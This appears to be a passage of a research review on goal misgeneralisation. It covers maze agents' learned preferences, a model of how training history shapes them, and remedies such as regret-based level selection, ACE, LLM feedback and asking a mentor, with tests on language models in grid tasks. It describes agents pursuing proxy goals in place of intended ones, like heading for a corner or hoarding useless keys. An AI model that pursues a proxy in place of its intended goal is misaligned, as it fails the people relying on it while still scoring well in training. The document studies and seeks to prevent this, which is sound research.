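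Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each object, for 3 million steps each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave them 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents counting the original 12. The other 190 agents had histories that included distractors, the extra objects that don't affect the reward.

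For the two-object tests, the researchers added green as a colour and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gave them 24 test objects, and they ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. Agents that trained without distractors had never seen two objects at once, so their training rewards did not determine which one they would choose.

### Do the agents have consistent preferences?

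Brown and Young summarise each agent's choices with Elo scores, a system invented for rating chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent picks object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means the agent picks A about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. In some episodes the agent reaches neither object, so the researchers treat "nothing" as another competitor and fix its score at zero. Suppose an agent reaches A first in 60% of episodes, B first in 20%, and neither in 20%. A beats both B and "nothing" by three to one, so A's score is 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191, and B's is zero. A negative score means the agent would let time run out more often than it would go to the object.

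One score per object is enough only if the agent's preferences are consistent with one another. If it prefers A to B by three to one and B to C by two to one, then under the formula it must prefer A to C by six to one, or 86% of the time. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Brown and Young tested this by splitting each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, fitting the scores to three groups and predicting the choices in the fourth. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of pairs, excluding near-ties where the agent's choices differed by less than 10 percentage points. Guessing would give 50%. The predicted percentages were off by about 9 points on average.

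The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were therefore mostly consistent, although nothing in training required this. This consistency doesn't show that the agents store values and compare them, because a network that simply reacted more strongly to pictures resembling its training goal would also choose consistently.

### What the agents learned to value

The researchers measured how much an agent values a single feature by averaging the agent's Elo scores for every test object with that feature. The value of "red", for example, is the average over six red objects.

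Shape usually had more influence than colour. Crosses were the most influential feature and black was the least, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, while one trained on a red cross preferred crosses. Different shapes might therefore have changed the average result.

Convolutional networks don't always favour shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time from photographs. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting each picture into small patches and shuffling them. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.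 In grid games, an apparent preference for colour can also come from the colour channel a network happens to use.

The first goal still affected what agents valued after the second stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it still strongly valued blue objects and diamonds. To test whether this held generally, Brown and Young compared agents whose histories differed in one feature of the first goal. Agents valued a feature much more if it had been part of their first goal, even when the second goal didn't include it.

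When the two goals had a feature in common, the second stage strengthened that feature and taught the agent less about the new one. In one case, an agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. With a shared feature, swapping the two stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. Without one, the researchers saw no strong effect of order. (Order also matters when developers train language models in stages, according to *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026).)

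The agents' rewards during training suggest why a feature shared by the old and new goals interferes with learning the new one. An agent's average reward often fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some training histories it didn't fall at all, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. An agent that goes to anything red will reach a red cross without learning about crosses, so training has little to correct.

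*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same mechanism in networks that sort points into two classes. In one arrangement, the network needed both coordinates to separate the classes. After a slight shift in the points, the horizontal coordinate was enough, and the network ignored the vertical one. Once a network classifies its examples correctly using one feature, those examples contribute little to further learning, so the network may never learn the other features.

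Psychologists had found a similar effect in animal learning, which they call blocking. If cue A already predicts an outcome and an experimenter then presents A and B together before it, the learner forms only a weak association with B. As *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains, Rescorla and Wagner accounted for this with the equation

ΔV_X = β(λ − ΣV_i)

Here ΔV_X is the change in the strength of cue X, β is a learning rate, λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and ΣV_i is the combined strength of all the cues present. If A alone has already brought the sum up to λ, B gains nothing. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes another term in the Rescorla–Wagner model, for salience, which makes more noticeable cues gain more strength. Brown and Young say this model partly inspired their own.

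### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young call their method latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ is a list of the ten possible features (four colours and six shapes), with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. S is a 10 × 10 table called the saliency matrix. It controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how far training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. The researchers call this second effect feature confusion.

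If the maze contains objects A and B, the predicted probability of reaching A first is

P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of zero. With only one object in the maze, the e^(v_B) term disappears.

For each stage of training, the method adjusts w in 100 small steps to increase

J = P + τ · h(P)

where P is the probability of reaching the training goal. The function h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so a positive τ prevents the simulated agent from becoming completely certain. The second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.

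With no distractor, the slope of J with respect to P is 1 + τ log((1 − P)/P). Since log((1 − P)/P) equals −v, the slope is 1 − τv. Training therefore raises the value of the goal until v reaches 1/τ, written τ⁻¹, and then stops. Each step changes w only in the direction Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. If training runs until it stops, the result is

w_new = w_old + [(τ⁻¹ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

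The numerator is τ⁻¹ minus the goal's current value, and it plays the same role as λ − ΣV_i in the Rescorla–Wagner equation.

This update is also a geometric projection. The settings of w that give the goal a value of τ⁻¹ form a flat surface, and training moves w to the nearest point on it. A second stage then projects w onto the surface for the second goal.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only four features, in the order (red, black, cross, ring). Let S be the identity matrix, so that all features are equally salient and there is no confusion between them. Set τ⁻¹ to 4 and start w at zero.

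A red cross has φ = (1, 0, 1, 0). Its value is initially 0, which is 4 short of the target, and training splits this difference equally between its two features, giving w = (2, 0, 2, 0). The agent then trains on a black cross, which is already worth 2 because the agent values crosses. Training splits the remaining 2 equally between black and cross, so w becomes (2, 1, 3, 0). The table compares this history with some others.

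| Training history | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Black cross | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black ring, then red cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Compare the agent that trained on a red cross and then a black cross with the one that trained only on the black cross:

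- **Persistence.** Red is still worth 2, although the second stage contained nothing red.
- **Strengthening.** Cross is worth 3 instead of 2, because both goals were crosses.
- **Inhibition.** Black is worth 1 instead of 2, because the agent already valued crosses.

Swapping these two stages swaps the values of red and black. Their order makes no difference for the red cross and the black ring, which share no features.

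The example also shows how training on a new goal can leave an agent preferring the old one. After the second stage, the black cross is worth 1 + 3 = 4, but the red cross is worth 2 + 3 = 5. If a maze contains both, the model predicts that the agent will go to the red cross 73% of the time and the black cross 27%. Only black crosses appear in the second stage, so the agent would still do well there and its training score would not reveal the preference.

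The matrix that Brown and Young fitted to their agents allows shape to outweigh colour, which an identity matrix does not. Starting from zero, the fitted matrix gives about 67% of a red cross's value to its shape, but only 44% of a red diamond's. This agrees with the experiments, where one agent preferred crosses to red objects and the other preferred red objects to diamonds.

Distractors change the calculation because training also lowers the value of whatever the agent might choose instead of the goal. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red ring, and S is again the identity matrix. Training raises the value of cross and lowers the value of ring. It raises the value of red only in proportion to the probability that the agent reaches neither object, so that value rises little further once the agent reliably goes to one of them. The distractor therefore works rather like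 a distinguishing level, since it separates the intended goal from the proxy "go to red things". The actual mazes penalise the wrong choice less than the model assumes, because an agent that touches a distractor loses only the time it spent getting there.

### What repeated projection implies

Mathematicians already knew this kind of update as the Kaczmarz method for solving systems of linear equations. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) describes how fitting a linear model to one task after another projects the current solution onto the set of solutions to each new task. If some solution fits every task, each projection also brings the model closer to the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

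In the example, (2, 1, 3, 0) gives the red cross a value of 5. A third stage on the red cross would bring its value back to 4 and give (1.5, 1, 2.5, 0). If training kept alternating between the two goals, w would approach (1.33, 1.33, 2.67, 0), where both crosses are worth 4, regardless of which goal came first.

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) proved in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* that a linear model trained on a long sequence of tasks in random order comes to do well on the earlier tasks too, even without repeating any. This holds if some solution fits every task. The result suggests that training maze agents on many goals in random order could weaken the effects of training history. Brown and Young used at most two stages, so they did not test whether real agents behave this way.

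### How much does the order matter?

Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents: 55 entries in S, plus τ and a starting value for w. They then removed parts of the model to see which were necessary. The losses in the table are average KL divergences, which measure how far the predicted shares of the three outcomes (object A, object B or neither) are from the observed ones. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero.

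| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Order-blind: ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| No feature confusion | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Memoryless: uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

The memoryless model does much worse than the full one, so the first stage clearly helps to predict an agent's choices. The order of the stages adds little. On held-out histories, Brown and Young measured a loss of 0.1532 for the full model and 0.1554 for the order-blind one, and this difference is smaller than the standard error of either loss.

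One reason is that few histories have a strong order effect to predict. Of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors, only 40 had two training goals that shared exactly one feature. Another 48 had goals with no feature in common, and 8 trained on the same object twice.

Even for those 40, an order-blind model can reproduce most of what happens. If the simulated agent in the example trained on both crosses at once, it would end at (1.33, 1.33, 2.67, 0). Red would keep some value, cross would be worth more than 2, and black less than 2. The order-blind model misses only the difference between red and black. Persistence, strengthening and inhibition are therefore evidence that the first goal matters, but only a comparison of reversed histories can show that the order of training matters.

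The last column of the table is a better test of order. The full and order-blind models should be the same when fitted to one-stage agents, because a single stage has no order. Any difference between their predictions for two-stage agents therefore comes from how they combine the stages. In this column, the full model's loss is about 8% lower. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a small part of the variation, and that their model may not yet describe them properly.

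The full model predicts the more common outcome for 87.71% of object pairs, excluding near-ties. Discarding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers this to 79.03%. The lower figure is the fairer one to compare with the Elo scores' 89.73%, since both measure only the choice between two objects. The Elo scores still have a large advantage, because they use the agent's choices on other pairs, while the model uses only the agent's training history.

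### Where the predictions could fail

In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. An agent might instead value red crosses without caring much about other red objects or other crosses. Brown and Young estimated how much this assumption raises the loss by fitting values directly to each agent's choices. The lowest possible loss was 0.0921 with a separate value for every object and 0.1247 with values that add up over features. The assumption therefore accounts for a little over half of the gap between the full model's loss of 0.1513 and the minimum of 0.0921. It may be a worse approximation for goals that don't divide neatly into a colour and a shape.

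The researchers trained only one agent for each history. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* showed that preferences can change with the random seed alone, so individual results, such as the agent that went on valuing blue diamonds, could be partly due to chance. The averages are more reliable because each feature appears in many histories. But a model that receives only the training history must make the same prediction for every seed, so it can't predict differences between seeds. Measuring the size of those differences would require training more than one agent per history.

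All the agents also used the same convolutional network design and the same algorithm, PPO, in the same kind of maze. The equations could apply to other networks, but the numbers in S describe how this network responds to these objects, each drawn in a 16 × 16 pixel square. An experimenter with a different game would first have to train and test enough agents to fit a new matrix. Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of salient features and earlier goals, in which case a matrix fitted after 3 million steps per stage would overestimate both.

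## Comparing remedies on the same testbed

If an experimenter knows which proxy an agent has learned, the obvious remedy is to add training levels that penalise it. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training works only once about a tenth of the mazes penalise the proxy. But an experimenter who hasn't noticed the proxy doesn't know which levels to add, and may have no reliable reward for them. Researchers have tested several other remedies on the same games, and each needs an extra resource, such as a program that searches for informative levels or a mentor who steps in during the test.

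### Choosing levels by regret

Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added a second program, the adversary, which picks levels where the agent's regret is high. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, and the mouse always goes to the corner. Its regret is zero in those 99 mazes and close to 1 in the other, so the adversary keeps picking that one, without any information about corners or proxies. Once the mouse learns to fetch the cheese there, its regret in that maze falls and the adversary moves on to others.

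When the researchers had the adversary pick the levels with the lowest return, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of its selection for most training mixes, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels. The regret-based programs soon discarded unsolvable mazes because they have zero regret.

The formal objective is called minimax expected regret:

min_π max_Λ G^R(π; Λ)

Here G^R(π; Λ) is the average regret of policy π under the intended goal R on levels drawn from the distribution Λ. The adversary chooses Λ to maximise this regret, and π is trained to minimise that maximum.

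Theorem 2 states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment.

1. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret in deployment is no higher than its worst-case regret.
2. By assumption, that worst-case regret is at most ε above the lowest achievable.
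3. The agent can see the whole level, so some policy plays every level perfectly. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and regret in deployment is at most ε.

The proxy-following policy that can pass ordinary training under Theorem 1 would fail this test by a wide margin, because the adversary can choose a distinguishing maze every time.

However, ε is a much stricter tolerance in Theorem 2, where it limits the loss in the worst level rather than the average loss over training levels, as in Theorem 1. A policy that fails badly in one maze out of a million does not qualify. Theorem 2 describes what a qualifying policy would do, but not whether training can find one. The blind spots on the cheese-position maps show that at least some trained agents did not meet the theorem's condition.

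The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong one ends the episode. Even the best mouse loses about 0.5 on average there. A mouse that goes to an empty corner half the time in ordinary mazes also loses about 0.5, so its worst case is no worse than the best mouse's, and the objective does not reward improvement. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning stalls in this situation, and proposed a refinement that continues to improve the policy in the remaining levels. The three grid games avoid the problem because the agent sees the whole board.

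### Replaying and editing levels

No program can search every possible maze, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two existing methods that approximate the adversary. Robust prioritised level replay, or PLR⊥, keeps a buffer of 4,096 high-regret levels. About two-thirds of the time, it generates new levels from the ordinary training mix, runs the agent on them only to estimate its regret, and adds those with high enough estimates to the buffer. The rest of the time, it trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates their regret estimates.

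*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which also edits levels. After each round of training, ACCEL makes small random changes to the levels it has just used and keeps the results that have high regret. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains that this method assumes regret varies smoothly, so a small change to a high-regret level will probably produce another high-regret level. In the main experiments, ACCEL made 12 changes to each level, adding or removing walls or moving the mouse's starting square, but it did not move the cheese.

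Editing matters most when distinguishing levels are extremely rare. A run of 200 million training steps has about 6,100 updates. If each of the 256 parallel games gets a new level whenever the program generates a batch, PLR⊥ samples about 3.1 million levels in a run. With α at 0.001%, about 31 of them come from the distinguishing generator, and PLR⊥ can only replay those. ACCEL generates fewer new levels and would find about 16, but it can edit each one into many variants.

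Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the researchers compared two:

sampled regret = best return so far in this level − current average return

exact regret = best possible return in this level − current average return

Computing exact regret requires a program that can solve the level. Such solvers exist for small mazes but not for most real tasks, so the researchers included this version to simulate a better estimator than is currently available. Sampled regret works in any game, but only if the agent has sometimes done well. If a mouse has never reached the cheese in a particular maze, its best return and its average return are both zero, so its estimated regret is zero too. A single accidental success raises the best return above the average, which makes the estimate positive.

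### Where regret-based training worked

In Cheese in the Corner, PLR⊥ and ACCEL both prevented goal misgeneralisation at α = 1% with either exact or sampled regret, while ordinary training failed. ACCEL with exact regret prevented it in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. Every other combination failed below some threshold, because the adversary found fewer distinguishing levels as α fell. PLR⊥ with sampled regret was the least robust.

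The researchers then varied what ACCEL's edits could do. The table describes the variants for Cheese in the Corner.

| Edits to each level | Effect on the cheese | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 ordinary edits | Stays where it was | The version in the main experiments |
| 11 ordinary edits, then one that places the cheese again | Random position with probability α, otherwise the corner | Worse than the main version |
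| 12 edits, each with a 1 in 12 chance of placing the cheese again | Unchanged in about 35% of cases, otherwise as in the row above | In between |
| 11 ordinary edits, then one that moves the cheese at random | Usually ends up away from the corner | Worked even at α = 0 |

The second variant does worse because its edits usually put the cheese back in the corner, destroying the distinguishing levels it has found. The success at α = 0 is less surprising given that the editing program could easily create the distinguishing levels that the training mix lacked. An experimenter with such a program could also use it to generate ordinary training levels.

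### Why ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests

ACCEL with sampled regret did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the game's distinguishing levels, so an agent that mostly collects keys rarely gets a high return on them by chance.

Suppose the agent opens one chest at step 60 and spends the rest of the episode on keys, for a return of 0.94. If it has never done better in that level, its sampled regret is zero. An efficient agent might earn 2.94, so the true regret is 2. Suppose also that in a training level with many chests, the agent once earned 2.94 and averages 2.70. Its sampled regret there is 0.24, so the adversary chooses this level over the first, although the agent has far less to learn from it.

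The measured mixes fit this explanation. Keys and Chests with sampled regret was the only case where the adversary did not generally pick distinguishing levels more often than they occur in the underlying mix. ACCEL did worse than PLR⊥, apparently because it could also fill its buffer with edited copies of the wrong levels. Ordinary training has no such bias and draws distinguishing levels in a constant proportion α.

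A better estimator might fix this. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes training a second agent and using the difference between the two agents' returns to estimate regret. This would help in Keys and Chests only if the second agent opened chests more efficiently. If it also hoarded keys, the difference would be close to zero. *PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters, which avoids estimating the best possible return.

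### Proposing several goals and asking which is right

Armstrong and colleagues designed ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation") for cases where the designer has new levels but no reward for them. They applied it to CoinRun.

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, recording which situations earned a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward information.
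3. ACE compared the new images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person could compare an image that scored highly under each candidate and choose the correct one.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The algorithm is proprietary, so the details of step 3 are not public, but Armstrong and colleagues describe it as using diversification. Diversification methods train several models that fit the labelled data equally well but rely on different features. Some use unlabelled data to make the models' predictions differ. ACE's two candidates agree on the training images but can disagree on an image of a coin halfway along a level.

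The ACE agent scored 71.70%, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version of ACE that skipped the human choice and trained on the average of the two candidates scored 65.42%. This version closed 22% of the gap between the always-move-right baseline and a perfect score, and the full method closed 36%. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping at the end wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin, which is better evidence of a changed goal than the scores alone.

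Some of the gain could come from practice, because only the ACE agents trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The extra practice was only 0.05% of the original 200 million steps, but training another agent for the same 100,000 steps with "reach the end" as its reward would show whether it mattered. ACE also depends on the intended goal being among the candidates. If it had proposed only "reach the wall" and "move right", choosing between them would not have helped.

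### Feedback from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) replaced the human judge with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. They used the Procgen maze and placed the cheese in a region of varying size around the top right corner. After 50 million training steps, they gave GPT-4 a text version of the mazes and the mouse's paths and asked how the training might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location could not be told apart.

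The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese anywhere, recorded 158 episodes, and asked GPT-4 to choose the better episode in each of 1,800 pairs. They presented each pair in both orders because GPT-4 tended to choose whichever episode came second. They used these choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts which behaviour GPT-4 would choose. The mouse trained for a final 25 million steps on its original mazes, with this model supplying the reward.

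The mouse earned more reward in the test than an ordinarily trained mouse for seven of the ten region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training. The new reward model might have penalised going to an empty corner, but the mouse never encountered one in those training mazes, so it still needed varied levels even with better feedback.

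GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 examples, though it solved only 10% of 50 mazes itself. Half of the paths reached the cheese, so guessing would have scored 50%. The result suggests that a supervisor can help without being able to do the task. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, and a current model would probably make fewer errors in judging mazes.

Telling the agent its goal in words is a more direct use of language, but there is little evidence that it helps. If an agent hears "get the cheese" only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, it can learn that the phrase means "go to the corner". *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn et al.) studied a simple environment where the experimenter could specify some goals explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain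 which one an agent chose.

### Asking a mentor for help

Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask for help during the test instead of changing its goal. They trained a weak agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, and an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the weak agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

The researchers first tried five triggers based on how uncertain the weak agent was about its next action. With one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. The others used the probability of the action it actually picked, the raw network scores behind each of these two probabilities, or the entropy of all the probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly. Setting the threshold at the 20th percentile of values from the training levels made the agent ask at about 20% of steps.

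All five triggers improved on the weak agent's unaided score, even when the agent rarely asked for help, and they did about equally well. But most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level.

These triggers detect the agent's uncertainty about its next action, not about its goal. Moving right had been correct almost everywhere in training, so the agent had little reason to be uncertain beside a misplaced coin. Standing at the end wall with no coin was unfamiliar because in training the level would have ended there.

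Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats inputs that land far from it as unusual. It barely improved on the action-based triggers when applied to the raw images, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did clearly better when applied to the weak agent's internal activations, but its requests were still unrelated to the appearance of a coin.

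Asking at random beat the action-based triggers and did about as well as the anomaly detector. An agent that asks with probability 0.1 at each step has a 96% chance of getting help at least once in its first 30 steps. Random requests therefore often come before the agent has passed the coin, when the expert can still guide it to the coin.

To see how well a trigger could do at best, the researchers trained two more policies directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. Both did far better than all the other methods, and better than the expert playing alone. The policy that took the raw image as input handed control to the expert at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that took only the weak agent's activations as input did so at 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This worked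 because many coins were on ledges.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's activations did not represent the coin, which would explain why no trigger based on them responded to it. The coin's position never changed the best action in training, so training put little pressure on the network to represent it. However, the evidence is indirect. A policy might ask for help near ledges because that is easier to learn, even if the activations contain some information about the coin. Their anomaly detector also used activations from the second-to-last layer, and earlier layers may contain information that is lost by that point. Training a probe to detect the coin at each layer would be a more direct test.

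Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help across 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. When they trained request policies on the test conditions, as Trinh and colleagues had done, policies whose input included the raw observation did better than those given only the agent's internal information in 15 environments. Their version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels but leaves the coin at the end, so these results concern unfamiliar situations in general, not goal misgeneralisation specifically.

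### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

The published scores cannot rank these remedies, because the studies gave their agents different kinds of help.

| Remedy | Access to distinguishing levels | Reward in those levels | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-based training (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | A share α of generated levels, plus edited copies with ACCEL | The true reward | A maze solver, for exact regret |
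| ACE (Armstrong and colleagues) | 50 levels for exploration, then 100,000 training steps | One that ACE inferred | One choice by a person |
| GPT-4 feedback (Nait El Barj and Sautory) | 158 recorded episodes, not used to train the policy directly | GPT-4's preferences | None |
| Asking for help (Trinh and colleagues) | None before the test | None | An expert trained on such levels, available throughout the test |

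Every remedy and an ordinarily trained agent should start with the same levels for distinguishing the true goal from its proxy. If ACE can use 50 levels with misplaced coins, one comparison agent should train on those 50 levels with the true reward for the same 100,000 steps. If it does as well as the ACE agent, ACE's advantage is that it needs less labelling. Likewise, if one remedy can use a level editor that moves the cheese, the other remedies and the ordinarily trained agent should have it too.

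Regret-based training finds levels where the agent scores badly, so it needs a reward that is correct in those levels. If a designer had mistakenly rewarded reaching the corner, a corner-seeking mouse would have zero regret, and the adversary would not detect the problem. ACE and GPT-4 feedback are meant for designers who lack a correct reward for those levels. Testing all the remedies with and without the true reward would show how much each depends on it.

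Help during the test also needs a penalty, or an agent could hand every decision to the expert. Danesh and colleagues subtract a fraction c of the expert's average reward per step for each step the expert controls. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and c is 0.5, each step under the expert's control lowers the score by 0.05 points. They compute the score for several values of c and combine the results, since users would value an expert's time differently.

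Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps, but the regret-based methods used more compute because they also had to run the agent on levels used only for evaluation. In the corner and dish games, they took about 80 minutes per run, compared with 40 for ordinary training. In the same time, ordinary training could run for 400 million steps instead of 200 million. Compute alone doesn't explain why most regret-based methods did better in the dish game, though, because ordinary training still did worse at the lowest values of α even after 1.5 billion steps. For asking for help, the compute used to train the expert should count too.

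Eight training seeds can separate a remedy that nearly always works from one that usually fails, but they can't rank two remedies that both work most of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained eight agents per setting in the corner game and three in the longer dish runs. Suppose one remedy works in all eight runs and another in four. If the two were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The second remedy would have to fail in five of its eight runs for this to fall below 5%. Trinh and colleagues tested on 1,000 environment seeds, but these vary only the levels, not the training of the weak agent.

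## What carries over to large language models

Grid agents start from random values and learn one small game, whereas a large language model has already trained on a huge amount of text before anyone gives it a task. People usually set the task in a prompt, and developers may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on a smaller set of examples. Two kinds of experiment help show whether the grid results apply to language models. In one, the models play grid games. In the other, researchers train or prompt them with examples in which two goals coincide, as the cheese and the corner do.

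### A language model and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grid navigation. The model was given a text picture of a grid and asked to move to a goal square one step at a time. It could reason in writing before each move. On 7 × 7 grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, and on 15 × 15 grids 79% were. Reflecting the grid, rotating it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. The model therefore showed no sign of a preference for a particular corner, unlike the mouse that headed for the top right.

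The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of trajectories, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

The 75% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about 3% of the model's moves in this grid were non-optimal, and random mistakes would go towards the key about half the time. In open space, two of the four directions usually bring an agent closer to any given object. Better evidence comes from a third grid with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed through a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of about 100 trajectories. If the routes were otherwise equally attractive, chance would give about 50%, with a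 standard error of 5 percentage points. The model also reached the goal slightly less often than in a matching grid without the key (71.4% against 75.5%), but a difference of four trajectories in a hundred could easily be chance.

This resembles Keys and Chests, where agents hoarded keys they couldn't use. But the model's weights stayed fixed in the grid and its goal came from the prompt, so this is not goal misgeneralisation from training there. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the prompt competed with associations from earlier training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. Testing this would require comparing models trained with and without text containing such associations. The model also did the intended task almost every time, so its behaviour does not meet the "low reward" half of the definition.

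A closer counterpart to Keys and Chests would fine-tune the model by reinforcement learning in grids where a key always opens a door, and then remove the door. The 17% from the model before this fine-tuning would be the baseline, and only an increase above it would be evidence that the new training had taught the model to value keys.

### A coarse map in the activations

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to tell what each square contained from the model's activations. A small neural network got up to 76% of squares right, on 11 × 11 grids, while a linear probe got 39%. On average, the neural network placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. After the model had finished reasoning, the network's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. The researchers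 think that reasoning shifts the activations from describing the grid to selecting a move.

A map like this could help show whether a model that steps away from the goal is pursuing something else or has the layout wrong. On average, 58% of the model's non-optimal moves would have been optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that many came from errors about the layout. But an inaccurate map will also make some bad moves look optimal by chance. This is most likely in grids with few walls, where several directions often shorten the route, and the figure was highest there, at 88%.

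The map can be decoded, but the evidence that it affects the model's actions is weaker. In preliminary tests, the researchers overwrote activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they overwrote every layer at once. Overwriting a single layer at the positions they had probed did not change them.

### Confusion can look like a goal

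Arghal and colleagues used fully visible grids because language models did badly when much of the grid was hidden. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps and walked into known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model when they tested it, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. In its written reasoning, it concentrated on its current position and neglected its earlier moves. Although the model was simply lost, an observer could probably find a hidden goal that fitted these paths.

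Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, report better results. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 19 × 21 grids. They gave the models the goal's location but showed them only the 5 × 5 area around their current position, plus whatever they had already uncovered. The models trained for reasoning reliably reached the goal in all three layouts, though not by the shortest route. The two studies are compatible because Sandfuchs and colleagues allowed 400 steps, more than fifteen times the 24 to 26 steps of the shortest routes, so a model could take long detours and still succeed.

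Some of these models also tended to move up or right, which could trap them in loops. In the cheese maze, a pull towards the top right was the sign of a learned proxy, but these models showed it without any training on cheese in that corner. Anyone recreating the cheese maze with a language model would need to measure this tendency first or put the cheese in a different corner.

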